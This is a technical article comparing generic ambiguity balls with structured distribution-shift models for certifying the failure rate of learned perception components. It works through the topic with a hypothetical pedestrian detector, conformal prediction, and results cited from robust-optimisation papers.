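# Structured models of distribution shift as alternatives to generic ambiguity balls

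## Guarantees for a learned component and the ambiguity balls that protect them

A learned component is a part of a larger system, such as the pedestrian detector in a car, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. To measure its reliability, engineers run it on fresh examples, count the failures and infer a failure rate. That rate applies to the distribution that produced the examples, the nominal distribution P. On the road, the component encounters a target distribution Q. The difference between P and Q is called distribution shift.

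One way to carry a guarantee from P to Q is to bound the failure rate over a set of candidate distributions, called an ambiguity set, in the hope that it includes Q. A common choice is an ambiguity ball, which contains every distribution within a chosen statistical distance of P. A ball assumes very little about how the distribution changes, so the bound is often too loose to use. Structured shift models instead let only named parts of the distribution change and hold the rest fixed, which tightens the bound as long as the real change fits that structure.

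### Contracts for perception

Software engineers have long used contracts to reason about systems built from parts. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) explains that an engineer annotates each component with assumptions on its inputs and guarantees on its outputs, and two components fit together if the guarantees of the first satisfy the assumptions of the second. This is hard to do for vision, because nobody can write down a formula for the images that contain a pedestrian. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) identifies the missing specification as the main obstacle to safety analysis and substitutes a perception contract, which maps the true state of the world to a set of permitted outputs. The real component's outputs must fall inside this set over some stated range of environments, and the vehicle must stay safe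 whichever permitted output it receives.

A learned detector will sometimes step outside any useful set, so the contract needs a probability. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, defines a contract as a pair of formulas, an assumption and a guarantee, and then asks how likely a random run of the system is to satisfy "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee". That likelihood has no meaning until someone fixes a distribution over runs. For a perception component the probabilistic contract usually takes one of two forms:

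- a failure rate, for example "the detector misses at most 2% of pedestrians";
- the coverage of a prediction set, for example "the reported interval contains the true distance in at least 90% of encounters".

The second form reduces to the first if a true value outside the set counts as a failure. In both forms, the contract is a number that depends on P.

The running example is a hypothetical pedestrian detector. Each encounter in its test data has one pedestrian in the camera's view, and a failure is a miss. Clear weather makes up 80% of encounters, with a 1% miss rate. Night makes up 15%, with a 4% miss rate, and fog 5%, with a 12% miss rate. The average miss rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.15 × 4% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.0%, so the contract "at most 2% missed" holds under P but fails on a foggy morning, when the detector misses 12% of pedestrians.

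Some methods treat operating conditions separately from the start. *CUBICS* (2026) gives a component one safety contract per operating situation and combines these into a global guarantee, which still depends on how often each situation occurs. A more careful model of the component does not remove the issue either. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds a stochastic model of an automatic braking system around the object detector YOLO11 in a driving simulator, and proves that the model errs on the safe side with high probability. Such a model still reflects the distribution its data came from.

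### Split conformal prediction and the step that fails

Split conformal prediction is a standard way to obtain a coverage guarantee without assuming anything about the shape of P. Suppose the detector also estimates the distance to the pedestrian, and the braking controller needs an interval that contains the true distance in at least a share 1 − δ of encounters. The engineer sets aside n recorded encounters that played no part in training, and then:

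1. picks a score s(x, y) that grows as the label y fits the input x less well, here the absolute error of the distance estimate in metres;
2. computes the score of each of the n calibration encounters;
3. sorts the scores and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the threshold;
4. reports, for each new image, every label whose score is no larger than the threshold, which here means the estimate plus or minus the threshold.

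With 99 calibration encounters and δ = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest error. If the new encounter and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution is the same in every order, then the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It is among the 90 smallest with probability 90/100, and in that case it does not exceed the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the detector is bad, but the intervals are then wide.

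Coverage guarantees have two limits even without any shift. Coverage is averaged over inputs, so it can be 90% overall but much lower in fog. It is also averaged over calibration sets. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure 1,000 times on ImageNet photographs in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, using 1,000 calibration images each time. Mean coverage was 0.901 against a target of 0.90, but only 54.7% of the calibration sets reached the target. Stricter versions of step 3 fix this by choosing a somewhat higher rank.

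If the new encounter comes from Q instead, its score no longer has a uniform rank among the old scores, which still come from P. The threshold is unchanged, so coverage becomes the probability, under Q, that the new score falls below a threshold set with data from P, and none of the four steps constrains that probability.

Distribution shift can reduce coverage substantially. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) calibrated 95% intervals around random-forest predictions on nine regression datasets, then changed only the distribution of the test inputs by reweighting them along their main direction of variation. Over 50 random splits per dataset, coverage often fell below 95%, sometimes far below, even with mild reweighting. Long and colleagues found that coverage on ImageNet images with added Gaussian noise fell from 0.87 at the lowest severity to 0.50 at the highest.

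Their driving experiment shows more clearly which shifts matter. They predicted vehicle positions six seconds ahead in the nuScenes dataset with a simple rule that assumes constant speed and heading. When they calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, the 90th-percentile error barely changed (23.9 m against 23.7 m). When they calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on turning ones, that error rose from 20.2 m to 29.7 m and coverage dropped to 0.669. The change of manoeuvre broke the guarantee because, unlike the change of city, it shifted the distribution of scores.

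### Ambiguity sets and worst-case risk

For an ambiguity set U, the worst-case failure rate is the supremum of the probability of failure under Q, over all Q in U. A contract that uses this rate as its bound holds for every distribution in U, but test data from P alone cannot show whether the real Q belongs to U. Enlarging U makes it more plausible that U contains the real Q, but it also raises the worst-case failure rate.

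Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study the general version, which allows any loss in place of a yes-or-no failure. They consider the largest expected loss over all distributions Q whose divergence from P is at most ρ. They use this quantity to train models, but it also certifies a fixed model. The density ratio w = dQ/dP measures how many times likelier an outcome is under Q than under P. The problem is to choose non-negative weights w with mean 1 that maximise the weighted average loss, subject to a cap on how uneven the weights are. Duchi and Namkoong point out that because the weights apply to input and label jointly, their formulation is more conservative than most domain adaptation methods, which let only the inputs shift.

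#### f-divergence balls

An f-divergence measures the unevenness of the weights with a convex function f that is zero at 1:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(w)].

The ball of radius ρ holds every Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. Three common choices of f are f(t) = t log t, which gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, f(t) = ½(t − 1)², which gives the chi-squared divergence, and f(t) = ½|t − 1|, which gives the total variation distance. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any single event. It is also the smallest share of probability mass that must be moved to turn P into Q.

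KL, chi-squared and total variation differ in how they treat outcomes that P rules out. Suppose the nominal distribution P contains no snow and Q contains a little. The density ratio is then infinite on the snowy encounters, and their contribution to the divergence depends on how fast f grows. For KL and chi-squared, f(t)/t goes to infinity, so any amount of snow makes the divergence infinite. As *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) stresses, such a ball contains no distribution with outcomes that the nominal one excludes, however large the radius. If the ball is centred on the recorded sample, it contains only reweightings of the recorded encounters. For total variation, the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) lists the limit of f(t)/t as ½, so the divergence stays finite. If Q has a 1% share of snow, the new mass adds half a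 percentage point to the divergence and the mass removed from the old outcomes adds another half, so a total variation ball of radius 0.01 includes Q.

#### Wasserstein balls

A Wasserstein ball around P contains the distributions Q that can be formed by moving P's probability mass a short distance. In the ∞-Wasserstein version, no mass may move further than ε; other versions limit an average of the distances moved. Mass may move to where P had none, so Q can include unseen outcomes, provided they lie near seen ones.

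To find the worst-case probability of failure under a limit on average transport cost, one moves probability mass from encounters that succeed to the nearest encounters that fail, starting with the shortest moves, until the limit is reached. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) works out this case in general form. Under an ∞-Wasserstein limit that lets the scores themselves move by at most ε, adding ε to a conformal threshold restores the guarantee. When Long and colleagues did this for the turning vehicles with ε = 8 m, coverage rose from 0.669 to 0.918, and the radius of the predicted region grew from 20.3 m to 31.1 m.

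It is hard to define "near" for camera images. Turning a limit on pixel changes into a limit on score changes requires the score's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the score can amplify a change in its input. In *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) found that an estimated constant gave a rather loose bound, so they used a small hand-picked factor instead. This worked in their experiments, but the guarantee is no longer proven. Their ambiguity set allows all the probability mass to move up to a distance ε and a share ρ of it to move anywhere.

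### The worst case for a yes-or-no loss

An f-divergence ball around a distribution of images has infinitely many dimensions, so searching it directly for the worst Q is hard. With a yes-or-no loss, however, only the total probability of failure matters, so the problem reduces to comparing two Bernoulli distributions. Cauchois and colleagues use this reduction for conformal prediction.

Let p be the failure rate under P and q the failure rate under Q. Split the average E_P[f(w)] into the part over failures and the part over successes. Over the failures the mean of w is q/p, and over the successes it is (1 − q)/(1 − p). Because f is convex, Jensen's inequality says that replacing w by its mean within each part can only lower the total. Every Q in the ball therefore satisfies

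p·f(q/p) + (1 − p)·f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ρ.

The left side is the divergence between two Bernoulli distributions with failure probabilities q and p. Conversely, any q that satisfies the inequality is attainable by multiplying the probability of every failure by q/p and that of every success by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The worst-case failure rate is therefore the largest q that satisfies the inequality. It depends on the detector only through p, and a computer can find it by bisection.

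For chi-squared the inequality becomes (q − p)² ≤ 2ρ·p(1 − p), which gives

q = p + √(2ρ·p(1 − p)).

With p = 2% and ρ = 0.05 the worst-case miss rate is 6.4%. (Cauchois and colleagues print the matching formula beside f(t) = (t − 1)²; the factor 2 belongs to the halved version, which they use elsewhere in the paper and which is the one adopted here.)

They state the result for coverage. Let β be the coverage under P. The lowest coverage anywhere in the ball is

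g(β) = the smallest z in [0, 1] with β·f(z/β) + (1 − β)·f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ,

and in this notation the worst-case failure rate is 1 − g(1 − p). The inverse answers the design question. If an engineer needs coverage τ under every Q in the ball, then

g⁻¹(τ) = the largest β in [0, 1] with g(β) ≤ τ

is the coverage to aim for under P. The robust version of split conformal prediction changes a single step: it takes the threshold at level g⁻¹(1 − δ) in place of 1 − δ. For 90% coverage over a chi-squared ball with ρ = 0.05, that means calibrating at 96.1%. The level depends on f, ρ and δ and not on P, which is why the method works without a model of the data. A shift in the images and labels can only shrink, in divergence, when one passes to the scores, so a radius that is valid for the former is valid for the latter.

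With n calibration examples, the guaranteed coverage is 1 − δ minus a term of order 1/n, provided that the true divergence of Q from P is at most ρ. If the true divergence is larger but finite, the theorem still gives a lower bound, which is g evaluated at the true divergence and applied to the coverage achieved under P. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually, but no one can calculate by how much without knowing the true divergence.

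#### Total variation: add the radius

Cauchois and colleagues restrict their theorem to functions f that grow faster than linearly, which excludes total variation. For total variation, the bound follows directly from the definition, which is the largest difference in probability over all events. "The detector fails" is one such event, so the failure rate under Q is at most p + ρ. In the coverage notation, this becomes g(β) = max(0, β − ρ), the form used in *When Environments Shift* (2026), a study of safe planning. The inverse adds ρ to the required coverage, up to a maximum of 1.

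The same argument covers conformal prediction. Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, use a calibrated threshold to decide when an optimisation program may stop searching, and they prove that its success probability under a shifted distribution is at least 1 − δ − ρ. They fix the calibration set, note that success is then a single event whose probability can differ by at most ρ between the two distributions, and average over calibration sets. Aolaritei and colleagues show that some sequence of distributions in the ball comes arbitrarily close to the full loss of ρ, so no analysis of the same ball can improve the bound.

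The rule is easy to use, but once ρ reaches δ, no finite threshold can guarantee the coverage target, because all the displaced mass might land on failures. A contract that tolerates 10% failures therefore holds only under shifts that move less than 10% of the mass.

### A hard winter for the detector

Suppose that next winter 60% of the car's encounters are in clear weather, 25% at night and 15% in fog, and that the detector performs in each condition as it did before. The miss rate rises to 0.6 × 1% + 0.25 × 4% + 0.15 × 12% = 3.4%. The density ratio is 0.75 in clear weather, 1.67 at night and 3 in fog. From these ratios we can compute how large each ball must be to contain that winter's distribution, and what guarantee it then gives.

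| Ball | Admits unseen outcomes | Smallest radius that contains the winter | Worst-case miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | no | 0.158 | 9.9% |
| KL | no | 0.120 | 12.0% |
| Total variation | yes | 0.200 | 22.0% |

The excess over 3.4% is conservatism, which the next section defines precisely. It arises because the worst-case distribution in the chi-squared ball makes every miss 4.9 times more likely and every detection slightly less likely, whatever the weather. The miss rate rises from 1% to 5.1% in clear daylight and from 12% to 42% in fog. Enlarging the ball to allow for more fog therefore also makes the bound cover a detector that misses five times as often in clear daylight. That protection is unrelated to winter, though it may be worth having if, for instance, the camera lens gets scratched.

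These figures also make the balls look better than they would in practice, because they depend on knowing the right radius. Long and colleagues stress that every method they compare needs the size of the shift as an input, and they list estimating it from data as an open problem. Cauchois and colleagues offer estimators, which they call well motivated but heuristic. Aolaritei and colleagues tried the chi-squared ball as a baseline, but they had to tune its radius by experiment and found coverage very sensitive to it.

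An engineer who believes that the weather will change and the detector will not can write that belief into the ambiguity set. Four structured models do so in different ways:

- Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs X changes while the distribution of Y given X stays fixed, so fog may become commoner but no harder to see through.
- Under subpopulation shift, the target is some part of the nominal population that makes up at least a share α of it, such as the night and fog encounters taken together, and nobody has to say in advance which part.
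- Under label shift, the distribution of the labels Y changes while the distribution of X given Y stays fixed, as when a school opens and more of the pedestrians are children who look just as children did in the test data.
- In a parametric family, a measurable environment parameter θ, such as fog density or illumination, indexes the possible distributions, and the guarantee covers a stated range of θ.

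Cauchois and colleagues considered this approach and decided against it. Validity under covariate shift requires the density ratio, which is hard to estimate for high-dimensional inputs. They also cite the statistician Michael Jordan's argument that in practice pure covariate shifts are no more plausible than general ones, especially where unobserved factors influence both inputs and labels. On that view, the 22% in the table is reasonable given how little is known about the shift. The case for structured models must rest on engineers often knowing more than the ball assumes, particularly about weather, and being able to check at least some of what they think they know.

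## What conservatism means and how to measure it

Conservatism is the amount by which a certified worst-case failure rate exceeds the failure rate under the shifts that can occur. In the hard winter above, the total variation ball gave a bound of 22.0% while the true rate was 3.4%, so 18.6 percentage points of the bound were conservatism. Test data from P do not provide the true rate, so someone has to decide which shifts can occur, using knowledge of weather, roads and cameras.

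### A larger change in the weather

Suppose the manufacturer starts selling the car in a northern country, where 20% of encounters are in clear weather, 60% at night and 20% in fog. The detector's miss rate in each condition stays the same, but its overall miss rate rises to 0.2 × 1% + 0.6 × 4% + 0.2 × 12% = 5.0%.

The density ratio is 0.25 in clear weather and 4 in the other two conditions. The KL divergence from the nominal distribution is therefore

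0.2 ln 0.25 + 0.6 ln 4 + 0.2 ln 4 = 0.83 nats,

where a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give. The total variation distance is 0.6, because 60% of the probability leaves clear weather. With p = 2%, a KL ball just large enough to contain this shift certifies a miss rate of only about 38%, and the total variation ball certifies 62%.

These figures are so far from 5.0% because the worst distribution in the ball uses the entire allowed shift to move probability from detections to misses. Moving one percentage point this way adds a full point to the miss rate. Moving the same point from clear weather to fog adds just 0.11 points, because the detector still catches 88% of pedestrians in fog. The ball permits both kinds of shift because it limits how uneven the density ratio may be, regardless of whether the unevenness comes from the weather or from the detector.

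In the KL ball, the worst case multiplies the probability of every miss by about 19 and of every detection by about 0.63. The detector then misses 23% of pedestrians in clear weather, 55% at night and 80% in fog. Clear weather still makes up 65% of encounters, compared with 20% in the northern country, so the worst case hardly resembles the shift that determined the radius. KL divergence splits exactly into a part for the mix of conditions and a part for the detector's behaviour within them. The change in the mix accounts for only 0.08 of the 0.83 nats, and the mix changes only because misses become more likely.

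For total variation, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, describe the worst case as a combination of two operations: deleting a share ρ of the probability where the loss is lowest, and adding the same share where the loss is highest. The worst-case risk is

(1 − ρ) × (average loss over the worst share 1 − ρ of outcomes) + ρ × (largest possible loss).

With ρ = 0.6, the worst 40% of encounters include all the misses, so their average miss rate is 2% / 0.4 = 5%. The formula gives 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 100% = 62%. All 60 added percentage points come from new misses, and none come from the deletion.

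### Three sources of a loose bound

Part of the conservatism comes from distributions in the set that cannot occur. An example is a distribution in which a detector misses 23% of pedestrians in clear weather, if nothing about the camera or the software has changed. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) criticizes Wasserstein-based sets for the same reason, since they can include many distributions inconsistent with the nominal one. It also criticizes sets that, like the KL ball, exclude all unseen outcomes. These two objections are in tension, because a set has to allow unfamiliar outcomes without including impossible distributions.

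A second part of the conservatism comes from enlarging the radius to cover a shift that is large but simple. Two numbers describe any mix of three conditions, yet the ball has to extend equally far in every other direction. Between the hard winter and the northern country, the true miss rate rises from 3.4% to 5.0%, while the KL bound rises from 12.0% to 38%. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) finds that optimising over a ball compares well when the size of the shift is known and its direction is not, because the radius represents the size. Here the engineer knows the direction, which a radius cannot express. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) links the two problems: a ball whose geometry fits the real uncertainty badly needs a larger radius to reach the true distribution, and so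 includes more implausible ones.

The remaining part comes from finite data. Suppose the 2% miss rate was estimated from 20 misses in 1,000 encounters. The 95% upper confidence limit is then 2.9%, and using it in place of 2.0% raises the KL bound from 38% to 42%. More testing shrinks this part but does not address the shift. *Welfare at Risk* (2025) reports that, in simulations of a policy's effect on a changed population, a bound with radius zero had essentially no coverage at any sample size. It recommends setting the radius near the anticipated shift and adding a margin that depends on the sample size.

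Structure addresses impossible distributions and inflated radii, but it can increase or reduce finite-data error. A bound that lets the share of fog grow depends heavily on the miss rate in fog. This test set has 6 misses in 50 fog encounters, which gives an estimated rate of 12% with a 95% upper limit of 22%. By contrast, *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) builds ambiguity sets from equations that state how each variable arises from its causes. The radius these sets need shrinks with more data at a rate that does not depend on the number of dimensions, whereas ordinary optimal transport needs far more data as dimensions increase.

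### Excluded risk

To measure what a structural assumption does to a bound, one can hold the radius fixed and compare the worst case with and without the assumption. Zhu, Wu and Xie (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations*, call the difference the excluded risk:

Δ = R − R_S,

where R is the worst-case risk over the full ambiguity set and R_S is the worst-case risk over its structured subset. It is never negative, because every distribution in the subset also belongs to the full set.

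For the detector, the structured subset contains only changes in the shares of clear weather, night and fog. Each ball below is just large enough to contain the northern shift, under which the detector's true miss rate is 5.0%.

| Ball | Radius | Worst case, full ball | Worst case, only the mix changes | Excluded risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 1.125 | 23.0% | 5.8% | 17.2 points |
| KL | 0.83 | 37.9% | 6.8% | 31.1 points |
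| Total variation | 0.60 | 62.0% | 8.6% | 53.4 points |

The structured KL bound is still somewhat conservative after the restriction. It is 6.8% rather than 5.0% because the subset still contains mixes with nearly half the encounters in fog. Knowledge of the climate could rule out those mixes too.

#### Bounds on the excluded risk

Zhu and colleagues study a different restriction, on shifts that move the inputs. Each input is a matrix X, such as an image or a map, and the shift adds a change Z to it. Every Z must combine a few fixed row patterns and column patterns, in amounts that may differ between inputs. They consider two budgets for Z. A Wasserstein budget limits the average squared size of Z to ρ². A moment budget limits the mean square of every weighted sum of Z's entries, so it can encode the belief that neighbouring entries change together.

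For the Wasserstein budget, let Z* be the worst-case change to each input when no restriction applies. Let a be the root-mean-square size of the part of Z* that the permitted patterns can reproduce, so that a lies between 0 and ρ. The excluded risk then satisfies

(2λ − L)·ρ(ρ − a) ≤ Δ ≤ (2λ + L)·ρ(ρ − a).

Here L is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss, and λ is the rate at which the unrestricted worst-case risk rises as ρ² increases. The result requires a smooth loss and λ > L/2, and the second condition holds when the radius is small enough. The two sides of the inequality are close when λ is large compared with L. The inequality does not apply directly to a miss rate, because a yes-or-no loss is not smooth, but the definition of excluded risk still applies.

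Both sides are zero exactly when a = ρ. The restriction therefore excludes no risk if and only if the permitted patterns can fully reproduce every worst-case change, regardless of how many other changes the restriction rules out.

The moment budget has a similar pair of bounds, for losses that depend on Z only through a fixed set of features:

tr[Λ(D − D_S)] ≤ Δ ≤ c·tr(D − D_S).

The matrix D is the budget available for changing those features, D_S is what remains of it under the restriction, and the trace tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The matrix Λ weights the lost budget by its effect on the worst case, and the constant c depends on the slope and curvature of the loss. The restriction excludes no risk if the patterns include the loss's features after the budget matrix has transformed them. This condition is also necessary if Λ is strictly positive. The transformation matters because,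 when the budget ties neighbouring cells together, smooth changes use less of it than abrupt ones.

#### The precipitation experiment

Zhu and colleagues tested the theory on 8,760 hourly precipitation maps, each an 80 × 80 grid. A linear model predicted average precipitation six hours ahead in 16 square regions. They chose both budgets so that the unrestricted worst-case risk was twice the nominal risk on the fitting data, and evaluated 730 later maps. They then restricted the changes to four row patterns and four column patterns, chosen in three ways:

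| Source of the patterns | Share of the worst-case increase excluded, moment budget | Share excluded, Wasserstein budget |
|---|---|---|
| Their theory | 0% | 0% |
| The features the loss depends on | 75.6% | 0% |
| Principal components of the maps | 94.3% | 24.4% |

Using the patterns from the theory reduced the number of free coordinates per map from 6,400 to 16 and left the worst case unchanged to numerical precision. The worst case was about 700 times faster to compute under the Wasserstein budget and 520 times faster under the moment budget. In a further test with 300 restrictions under each budget, every excluded risk fell between its two theoretical bounds.

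Shrinking an ambiguity set tightens the bound only if it removes the worst-case distributions. In the detector example, the KL ball of radius 0.83 gives a bound of 37.9%. Fixing the mix of conditions at its nominal shares while letting the detector's behaviour change removes every distribution with a different mix, including the real northern one, but lowers the bound only to 35.9%. Fixing the detector's behaviour and letting the mix vary instead lowers the bound to 6.8%.

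The principal components are a natural way to describe realistic variation because they capture the directions in which the maps usually differ. Under the moment budget, they give a bound only slightly above the nominal risk. This is a large gain if the changes they exclude cannot happen, but if those changes are merely rare in past data, the bound misses a risk of the same size. Excluded risk measures how much depends on assuming that these changes cannot happen, and it is equally large in both cases.

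### How the gap grows with the shift

*Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (Cai, Jiang and Li, 2024) compares a structured method with a ball in an example small enough to solve by hand. A decision-maker sees a number z, chooses x between −1 and 1, and incurs a cost of c·x, where c equals z plus independent noise. The best choice is −1 if c is probably positive and 1 if c is probably negative. A cautious decision-maker who cannot establish the sign of c at confidence level α chooses 0, which makes the cost zero, so the probability of choosing 0 measures conservatism.

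Under covariate shift, the mean of z moves from 0 to s while the distribution of c given z stays fixed. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of z and the noise, Φ the standard normal distribution function, and k = (σ₂/σ₁)·Φ⁻¹(α). The structured method chooses 0 with probability

Φ(k − s/σ₁) − Φ(−k − s/σ₁),

which tends to zero as s grows. A larger shift makes z more clearly positive, and the method can use that information.

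The alternative is to guard against every pair of means for c and z within a distance R of the origin. The real shift moves both means to s, so R must be √2·s. But the ball also contains distributions in which the two means move in opposite directions, and in those z is a misleading guide to c. As s grows, the decision-maker who guards against all of them chooses 0 almost always. With σ₁ = σ₂ = 1 and α = 0.8, both methods choose 0 in 60% of cases when there is no shift. At s = 2, the formulas of Cai and colleagues give 12% for the structured method and 95% for the ball. (Their formula for the ball takes R as the largest possible gap between the two means, which is really √2·R. The corrected figure is 99.8%.)

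The comparison idealises both methods by giving the ball exactly the right radius and the structured method a perfect density ratio. Cai and colleagues prove that, when the ratio is estimated, coverage differs from its target by at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the calibration sample grows, and the second is the total variation distance between the true target distribution and the one implied by the estimated ratio. If an engineer ignores the shift and sets the ratio to 1, the second term is the full distance between P and Q. Using structure therefore replaces the problem of conservatism with the problem of estimating the ratio, which may or may not be easier.

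In the simulations, correcting for the shift with an estimated density ratio usually raised coverage to at least the target of 0.8. The mean of every covariate moved from 0 to 1. With four covariates, coverage was 0.55 without a correction and 0.81 with a ratio estimated by a neural network trained to tell the two samples apart. With eight covariates, coverage was 0.42 without a correction and 0.83 with the same estimator. Kernel mean matching, another estimator, reached only 0.75 with eight covariates.

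### Conservatism in prediction sets

When a contract is about coverage, a conservative method produces prediction sets that are larger than necessary. Long and colleagues measured this in an August 2026 study, using ImageNet photographs with artificial noise, motion blur or fog. The classifier chooses among 1,000 labels, and the score of a label is 1 minus the probability the classifier assigns to it. In each of 200 trials, they set a coverage target of 90%, calibrated on 1,000 clean images and tested on 49,000 corrupted ones.

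The table gives their results for the mildest motion blur. The Wasserstein sets allow scores to move by up to 0.008. The Lévy-Prokhorov sets allow scores to move by 0.002 and let 2% of the probability move anywhere. Some methods also correct for finite calibration data, either by choosing a higher rank among the calibration scores or by adding a further radius of 0.02 to the threshold. A trial is vacuous if the threshold exceeds 1, because the prediction set then contains all 1,000 labels.

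| Shift model | Finite-data correction | Mean coverage | Calibration sets reaching 90% | Median labels in set | Vacuous trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.874 | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Wasserstein | higher rank | 0.948 | 100% | 4.4 | 3.0% |
| Wasserstein | added radius | 0.918 | 73% | 2.7 | 3.5% |
| Lévy-Prokhorov | average coverage only | 0.907 | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Lévy-Prokhorov | higher rank | 0.960 | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
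| Lévy-Prokhorov | added radius | 0.967 | 98% | 10.7 | 34% |

The last row has the highest mean coverage partly because it lists every label in a third of the trials. Allowing 2% of the probability to go anywhere pushes the threshold close to 1, and the added radii push it over. Most of that addition is unrelated to blur, because the finite-data radius is ten times the permitted movement of the scores. Coverage alone does not show this, so a fair comparison also needs the set sizes and the number of vacuous trials.

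With a fixed budget, the Lévy-Prokhorov method with the higher rank kept its guarantee for all three corruptions only at the two lowest of five severities. At the highest severity, the version with the added radius still reached the target for about 40% of calibration sets, but it did so by returning vacuous prediction sets. At the second severity, the smallest budget that Long and colleagues tried was enough to meet the guarantee for fog, but noise and blur needed larger budgets. A ball sized for noise is therefore larger than necessary for fog at the same nominal severity.

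### When a ball cannot distinguish two classifiers

F-divergence balls also fail to help in choosing the more robust of two components, which even a loose bound might do if it were lower for the more robust one. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves that, with 0-1 loss, the classifier with the lower worst-case error is always the one with the lower ordinary error, as long as the worst case stays below 100%. Once it reaches 100%, the ball no longer distinguishes between the classifiers.

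The result holds because the worst-case rate depends on a detector only through p. Suppose a second detector misses 2.1% of pedestrians in every condition. Over the KL ball of radius 0.83, the worst-case rate is 37.9% for the detector in the running example and 38.4% for the second, so the first ranks better even though it fails in fog. If only the mix of conditions may change, the worst-case rates are 6.8% and 2.1%, and the second ranks better.

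Training usually replaces the yes-or-no loss with a smooth surrogate, such as the logistic loss, so Hu and colleagues prove two further results:

- If the learner may choose any measurable function and knows the nominal distribution exactly, robust training has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier. The function f must be differentiable, and the surrogate must belong to a class that includes the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses.
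- With finite data and a restricted model that outputs a single number, every stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, meaning one that reacts more strongly to badly misclassified examples. In binary classification, under a mild condition that always holds for KL, the steeper loss still aims at the best classifier for the nominal distribution.

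Despite the second result, robust training can still be useful for regression, because the loss used in training is often the one that matters in deployment. But a steeper loss also makes a regression model more sensitive to outliers.

All three proofs rely on the adversary's freedom to weight each example separately, which in practice means giving more weight to examples with higher loss. Hu and colleagues therefore tie the weights together. The user sorts the data into groups, for instance by class, place or time of collection, and the adversary may change only the shares of the groups. For a chi-squared ball that is not too large, the worst-case risk then becomes

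ordinary risk + √(2ρ) × (standard deviation of the risk across groups),

with ρ as defined for the halved chi-squared divergence. For the detector in the northern country, √(2ρ) is 1.5 and the standard deviation across conditions is 2.5 points, which gives the 5.8% in the earlier table. The full ball uses the same formula with the standard deviation across individual encounters, which is 14 points, and so gives 23%. Grouping removes the variation between hits and misses within a condition and keeps the variation between conditions.

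Hu and colleagues compared ordinary, robust and structured training on eight datasets, using linear models and a KL radius of 0.5. They made twelve comparisons, eight with groups based on class and four with groups based on subcategories. Unstructured robust training had a lower worst-case error over group shares than ordinary training in only two of them. Structured training had a lower error than ordinary training in eleven, and in the twelfth its error was 39.6%, against 39.5% for ordinary training. Structured training did well partly because it trains on the kind of shift that the test measures. It can also be less accurate when nothing shifts. On the Adult census dataset, it cut the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the error without a shift from 15.3% to 18.7%.

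## Covariate shift with a bounded density ratio

The grouped ambiguity sets of Hu and colleagues let the shares of a few groups change. Covariate shift extends this idea to individual inputs. The distribution of the inputs X may change in any way, while the distribution of Y given X stays fixed. For the detector, X is the camera image and Y is the true scene in front of the car. The conditional risk r(x), the probability of a failure given image x, is therefore the same under P and Q, and the density ratio w depends only on the image.

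The guarantees also require overlap, meaning that Q puts no mass where P has none. If both premises hold, an engineer who knows w can compute the failure rate under Q from data labelled under P. If w is unknown, the engineer can estimate it from unlabelled target images, which a car collects by driving.

### The two premises on camera images

A detector always gives the same output for identical pixels, but whether that output is right depends on what was in front of the camera, and in fog the pixels often leave this unclear. Suppose an image shows a grey upright shape in fog. On the motorways in the nominal data, such a shape might be a pedestrian one time in ten and a post otherwise. In northern towns, where people walk in fog, it might be a pedestrian four times in ten. The same image then has a different risk of a miss, so Y given X has changed. The premise that Y given X stays the same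 is most credible for sharp daylight images, where the pixels determine the label whatever the surroundings, but the detector rarely fails on those. It is least credible for the images on which the detector fails most.

Adding information to X, such as the type of road, makes the premise more credible because it separates motorway shapes from town shapes. It also makes the two input distributions easier to tell apart, which moves w further from 1.

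If the test data come from a region without snow and the car then meets snow, overlap fails, and no reweighting of the test data can represent the snowy images. If snow makes up 3% of the target, a reweighted failure rate covers only the other 97%, and a safe bound has to add the full 3 percentage points. A finite sample cannot confirm overlap. Finding no snow in 1,000 encounters shows only that its nominal share is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With a 3% share in the target, the density ratio on snow is then at least about 10 and possibly infinite.

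Someone can detect a lack of overlap by looking through unlabelled target images for snow, but needs labelled target data to tell whether Y given X has changed.

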